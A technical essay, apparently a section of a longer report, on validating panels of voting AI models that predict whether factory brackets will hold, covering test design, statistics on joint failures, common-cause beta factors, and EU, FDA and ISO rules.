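Wu and Hsieh also warn that equal votes made sense only while the three models were about equally good. After Anthropic released the stronger Claude Fable 5, two weaker models could outvote the best one on the decisions that voting was introduced for. They suggest giving stronger models more weight, or letting the strongest decide while the others criticise its choices, but have tested neither.

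## What must be shown before a panel is used

Before replacing the rig test with five models, the engineer needs evidence of how those five models, combined by that aggregator, perform on brackets like the ones the factory makes. Other people's tests cannot provide this evidence, because models share many more errors on some tasks than on others.

### Define the decision first

"The panel assesses brackets" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that the factory will skip the rig test when all five models predict that a bracket will hold, but only for brackets that are made from one of three named aluminium alloys and carry a steady load of up to 20 kilonewtons. Every other bracket goes to the rig, including any that will vibrate in use.

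The draft *Annex 22*, which covers AI in medicine manufacturing, sets out this step in detail. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, released it for consultation in July 2025. Under the draft, a manufacturer describes all the common and rare variations in the data a model will receive, and divides them into subgroups where appropriate. Before the acceptance test begins, an expert in the process sets the pass marks, which may differ between subgroups.

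The pass marks must be set so that the model does at least as well as the process it replaces. A factory therefore has to measure how often its present method goes wrong, which many may never have done.

### Test the whole panel

The test should use the same model versions, instructions, settings, aggregator and abstention rule that the factory will use. Testing the members one at a time would miss their joint failures.

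If an engineer rewords the models' instructions after seeing the test results, the held-out test cases have become training cases. The draft Annex 22 would therefore bar people who have seen the test data from training the model unless they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it. It would also require manufacturers to record when and how many times they have used each set of test data. With commercial language models, the factory can't know what the developer trained on, so its own unpublished rig results are safer to test with than a public benchmark.

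The program that marks the answers needs checking too. The first one Chen used picked out the wrong letter from long-winded answers, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. An error that large could easily make the wrong model look best.

For each case, the engineer should record every model's answer and count how many models gave the same wrong answer. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), about AI agents that vote on whether to approve an action, recommends tracking how much of the vote can go to a single wrong answer rather than how many different suppliers are on the panel. If the factory acts when four of five models agree, the engineer needs to know the share of cases in which at least four give the same wrong answer.

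The engineer should choose the best single member on one set of cases and compare it with the panel on another. Only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 brackets, the panel is right on 20 that the best model gets wrong, and wrong on 12 that the best model gets right. The panel is ahead by 0.8 percentage points. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the lead is a weak reason to pay for four more models.

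### How many cases a claim needs

A test without any joint failures does not prove that joint failures never happen. If their true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without a joint failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 cases without a joint failure, and considerably more if even a few occur.

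| Joint failures seen | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The engineer has to set the number of test cases in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the count looks good will eventually pass a panel that should have failed.

A panel's true rate of joint failure must also be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the panel will get through 30,000 cases without a joint failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

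The cases must also be independent. If 30,000 brackets consist of 300 designs with a hundred near-identical copies each, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases. Each subgroup with its own claim needs its own cases, so a limit of 1% for each of three alloys requires 900 brackets. If the claim is about unanimous answers, only brackets with unanimous answers count. A panel that is unanimous 45% of the time would need about 67,000 brackets to produce 30,000 such answers.

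Testing 300 brackets on the rig at 2,000 euros each would cost 600,000 euros. But the factory already tests every bracket, so the panel can make predictions alongside these tests for a few months without influencing any decisions. The evidence then costs little more than the models' fees. This would not work for a limit of 1 in 10,000 unless the factory makes tens of thousands of different brackets. It is hopeless for the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours, because a single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to fly the three billion failure-free hours required.

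### A ceiling on what voting or routing can gain

The same held-out cases can show early on whether a panel is worth pursuing. Since neither a vote nor a router can beat 100% minus the all-wrong rate, the most that either can gain over the best single model is

maximum gain = 100% − all-wrong rate − accuracy of the best model.

A test only estimates the all-wrong rate, so Chen puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around the estimate. This interval is calculated directly from the probabilities of the possible counts, without assuming that the counts follow a bell curve, so it suits rare events. If all five models are wrong on 30 of 1,000 brackets, the 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 2.0%, only 2.5% of tests of this size would find 30 or more such brackets, and if it were 4.3%, only 2.5% would find 30 or fewer.

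For a given accuracy of the best model, the lower limit of 2.0% gives the highest ceiling on the gain that the data allow. If the best model is right on 96% of brackets, no vote or router is likely to gain more than 100 − 2.0 − 96, or 2.0 percentage points. Because the 96% is also an estimate, the engineer can replace it with its own lower limit, 94.6%, which raises the ceiling to 3.4 points. If a gain of 3.4 points would not justify the cost of the extra models, the engineer can stop before building anything.

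In Chen's main mathematics test, the best of 67 models was right on 83.6% of questions, and the lower limit on the all-wrong rate was 3.0%. The ceiling on a panel's gain over the best model was therefore 13.4 points, but a panel may not achieve that gain in practice. On an easier mixture of questions, Chen had GPT-5-mini read each question, along with a description of every model's strengths, and pick a model to answer it. It picked the best overall model every time, so it gained nothing over using that model alone. A low ceiling is enough to reject a panel, but only a test of the whole panel can show that it is worth using.

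When a test of *n* questions contains no all-wrong cases, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Chen found no all-wrong cases in 130 science questions, and so could claim only that their rate was below about 3%.

### Change the conditions and plant errors

A panel that works well on last year's brackets may fail on next year's, so the engineer should also test it on cases just outside the permitted range, such as a fourth alloy, a heavier load, or a drawing in another format. The panel should refer these cases to the rig. If the models answer them confidently and agree, the factory needs a separate check that blocks such cases before they reach the panel.

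Errors in shared information are harder to find because the models may be working correctly. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) lists common sources, such as a corrupted search index, a shared stream of sensor data, or a software tool that every model calls.

The engineer can plant such errors, for example by putting the wrong alloy on 60 drawings and counting how many the panel flags. If it flags none, the 3/*n* rule implies that the true detection rate is probably below 3/60, or 5%, so having five models read the same drawing offers almost no protection against a mistake in it.

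### Decide in advance when the panel must stop

The engineer should choose the abstention rule before the final test. If the engineer tried several rules on the test cases and kept the one that did best, that rule would look safer than it is. The draft Annex 22 asks manufacturers to consider having a model report "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

A shutdown rule takes the whole panel out of use, whereas abstention applies only to single cases. Suppose the factory has claimed that at most 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, and it sends 100 randomly chosen unanimous cases to the rig every month. It could stop using the panel if four or more are wrong. At a true error rate of 1%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the error rate rose to 5%, the factory would have a 74% chance of stopping the panel within the first month.

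Some events should stop the panel without any statistical analysis. If one supplier's service fails, the remaining four models are a different panel, and they will be unanimous more often than all five were. The program should not continue with four votes unless someone has tested that panel too. The factory must also keep the rig and the people who can run it, so that it can fall back on them when the panel stops.

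### Use a different kind of check where one exists

A check that works differently from the models can strengthen a panel far more than extra models can, though adding a sixth or seventh model is usually easier. In the earlier panel with shared failures, 11% of unanimous answers were wrong with five models and 23% with ten. Suppose the engineer instead keeps the five models and adds a stress calculation based on the laws of mechanics. If the calculation contradicts 80% of the wrong unanimous answers and 5% of the right ones, only 2.6% of the unanimous answers that match it are wrong.

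That benefit disappears if the calculation takes its input from the same faulty drawing. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection systems that rely on different physical quantities, signal paths or power sources. For instance, a failure in a detector's cooling can show up in the flow, pressure or temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Similarly, the engineer could measure the metal's hardness instead of trusting the alloy named on the drawing.

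For mathematics and software, the different kind of check may be a formal proof, in which a computer verifies every step. The number of models that agreed with the conclusion then no longer matters. But the proof covers only the statement as written. A proof that the stress in a bracket stays below a certain limit does not show that the bracket is safe if the limit is for a different alloy.

Where a measurement is cheap, users may not need to make a strong claim about the panel. A chemist who will test every suggested compound anyway can use a panel just to decide which to test first. A wrong answer then wastes some laboratory time but does not reach a patient.

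### How safety engineers count common causes

Safety engineers have long known that a single cause can disable several supposedly redundant parts at once. They call this a common-cause failure and include a figure for it in their calculations. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, such as emergency stops.

If such a cause defeats both of two barriers with probability *q*c, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

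chance that both fail = *q*c + (1 − *q*c)*q*₁*q*₂.

The usual way to estimate *q*c is with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each of two gas detectors misses 1% of leaks.

| β | Both detectors fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.059% |
| 10% | 0.108% |
| 15% | 0.157% |

Even a β of 5% makes a double failure almost six times as likely as it would be with independent detectors. At that level and above, nearly all of the risk of a double failure comes from the shared cause, so reducing each detector's other failures hardly helps.

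Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β for their own plant, so IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the checklist's 37 questions, such as whether the channels have separate cables, whether their sensors use different physical principles, and whether their designers worked without communicating. Each answer earns points, and more points mean a lower β. The resulting β is between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the decision.

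Those figures may be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six oil and gas installations and compared the results with the values in an industry handbook.

| Equipment | β in the handbook | β suggested by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
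| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

The suggested values depend partly on how one counts failures. Of 54 dangerous failures in level transmitters, 13 came from three events, one of which disabled nine transmitters. Counting all 13 gives a β of 24%, while treating every event as a double failure gives 13%. Hauge and colleagues also counted failures with the same cause in different safety systems, which can make β too high for any one system. Results varied greatly between installations, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. Still, every suggested value is at least about twice the handbook figure, and most are above the 10% maximum in IEC 61508.

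Hauge and colleagues separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. For example, sand in a pipe may be the root cause, and the coupling factor is having two similar valves in that pipe. A plant can filter out the sand, move one of the valves or replace it with a different type. With different types, though, technicians get less practice on each one and may make more mistakes.

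### From valves to learned models

The idea of a common cause applies well to AI models. A misleading drawing is a root cause, and the coupling factor is that all five models read it. The figures in IEC 61508, however, are a poor fit. Suppose two models each err on 10% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.34, the value for language-model judges from different families. To match their number of joint errors using the formula above, the engineer would need a β of about 36%, several times the standard's highest value.

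Nobody can simply extend the checklist to models either. Rao and colleagues point out that the standard does not explain how the points for each question were set, so there is no basis for deciding how many a panel should earn for, say, having members trained on different data. Measurements of shared errors do suggest that having members from different suppliers should earn very few.

Standards bodies have begun to deal with learned models directly. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarise a draft of TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes three ways to make a machine with an AI component safer:

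- a simpler backup without AI, which takes over when something seems wrong
- a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits
- several AI models with a vote or another aggregator

The draft uses several models only when there is no backup and there are no safe limits. An engineer who has a rig, or a simple formula for the maximum safe load, should therefore build on that before relying on a vote among models.

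ISO/IEC's final-stage draft *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) has a clause on redundancy, ensembles and diversity. For redundant models, it recommends different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and types of AI. The list is a sensible guide to building a panel, but every item describes how the models differ in origin or design. An engineer could follow all of them and still have models that fail on the same brackets, so the engineer still needs to count the joint failures.

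TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI. DIN, the German standards body, still listed the first part of TS 22440 as a project in 2026 in *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Road vehicles are getting a separate series, but ISO registered its first part, on vocabulary, as a new project only in October 2026.

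### What the official texts require

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, and their providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* states that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup plans, but it does not mention shared errors. A supplier could therefore present five models as redundancy without showing that they fail on different cases, although the system would still have to be accurate and robust overall.

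Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, which is especially relevant to panels because people readily follow unanimous advice.

Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on July 27, 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products.

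The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one of the grounds for classing an AI system as high-risk. Under the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the system's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and quality control unrelated to safety does not count. The engineer's panel probably falls outside the high-risk rules in any case, because it stays in the design office and is not part of a product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function inside a machine will move from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules.

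The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports decisions about drugs. It has seven steps, starting with defining the question the model should help answer and the model's exact role. The evidence needed depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences of a mistake. In one example, the risk is high because a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A panel's influence also depends on its rules. If people review only the disagreements, the panel alone decides every unanimous case. The seven steps don't include a test for errors shared between models.

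The draft Annex 22 is the strictest of these texts. It excludes large language models from critical uses in medicine manufacturing, along with any other model that can give different outputs for the same input. That would rule out most of the language-model panels discussed so far. Where the draft refers to a model made up of several models, it describes a chain in which each one handles a different step, not a panel whose members all answer the same question.

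The exclusion may be dropped. Many respondents to the consultation wanted risk-based rules instead of a ban, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the exclusion and planned a workshop on the annex for June 30 and July 1, 2026. In November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the annex as a draft.

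Older safety rules, written without AI in mind, deal with common causes much more directly. A 1971 design criterion for US nuclear plants calls for protection systems to use different functions, component designs or operating principles, as far as practical, so that one cause cannot disable the protection. Norway's petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers, and Hauge and colleagues did their review partly to help companies meet that requirement.

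None of the AI texts requires anyone to measure how often several models fail together. Even CSIRO's design pattern, which recommends combining models for reliability, lists extra work, skills and training time as drawbacks but not shared errors. A buyer who wants the joint failure rate will have to ask for it in the contract or measure it.

### After the panel goes into use

Evidence from before the launch describes the panel as it was then. To know whether it still applies, the factory has to log every member's answer as well as the combined one, along with the model versions, settings, instructions and documents that the models read. Without the separate answers, nobody can later tell whether the members shared an error or the aggregator introduced it. The log should also contain the final decision and, once known, what happened to the bracket.

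The 2024 version of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A bracket may crack after ten years, so a factory should keep its logs for the life of the product.

Commercial developers update and retire their models on their own schedules, so a panel with models from five suppliers changes often. An update that improves one model can make the panel worse. Suppose models A and B each err on 100 of 1,000 brackets, including 40 that both get wrong. On another 120 brackets, exactly one of them is wrong, so model C has the deciding vote.

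| Model C | C's errors in total | C's errors when it decides | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| New version | 80 | 50 | 90 |

The new version makes 20% fewer errors, but the panel that includes it makes 50% more. Someone who checked only the supplier's benchmark scores would have thought the update was an improvement.

Under change control in the draft Annex 22, the manufacturer documents every change to the model, the system or the process around it, and decides whether the model needs retesting. It must fully justify any decision not to retest. For a panel, the safest rule is to retest the whole panel whenever one member, the aggregator or a shared source of information changes. The factory should fix the exact version of each model where suppliers allow it, contractually require them to give notice of changes, and reserve some unused test cases for each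 retest.

Incident reports should explain what caused a shared error and why several models made it. In the oil and gas review, staff often replaced a failed detector with another of the same type, or cleaned a stuck valve and put it back into use, without finding out why it had failed. Rewording a panel's instructions until the models get the failed case right is equivalent, because it fixes one case and may leave the same misunderstanding in hundreds of others. Close calls should also be reported, such as a wrong unanimous answer that the rig happened to catch.

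One named person should be responsible for all of this and have the authority to stop the panel without first proving that it has failed. Each of the five suppliers can point to its own model's good record, but none has tested the combination. The same person should sign the description of permitted cases and approve every change to it, because the most tempting changes are small ones, such as letting the panel judge a new alloy that resembles the original three.
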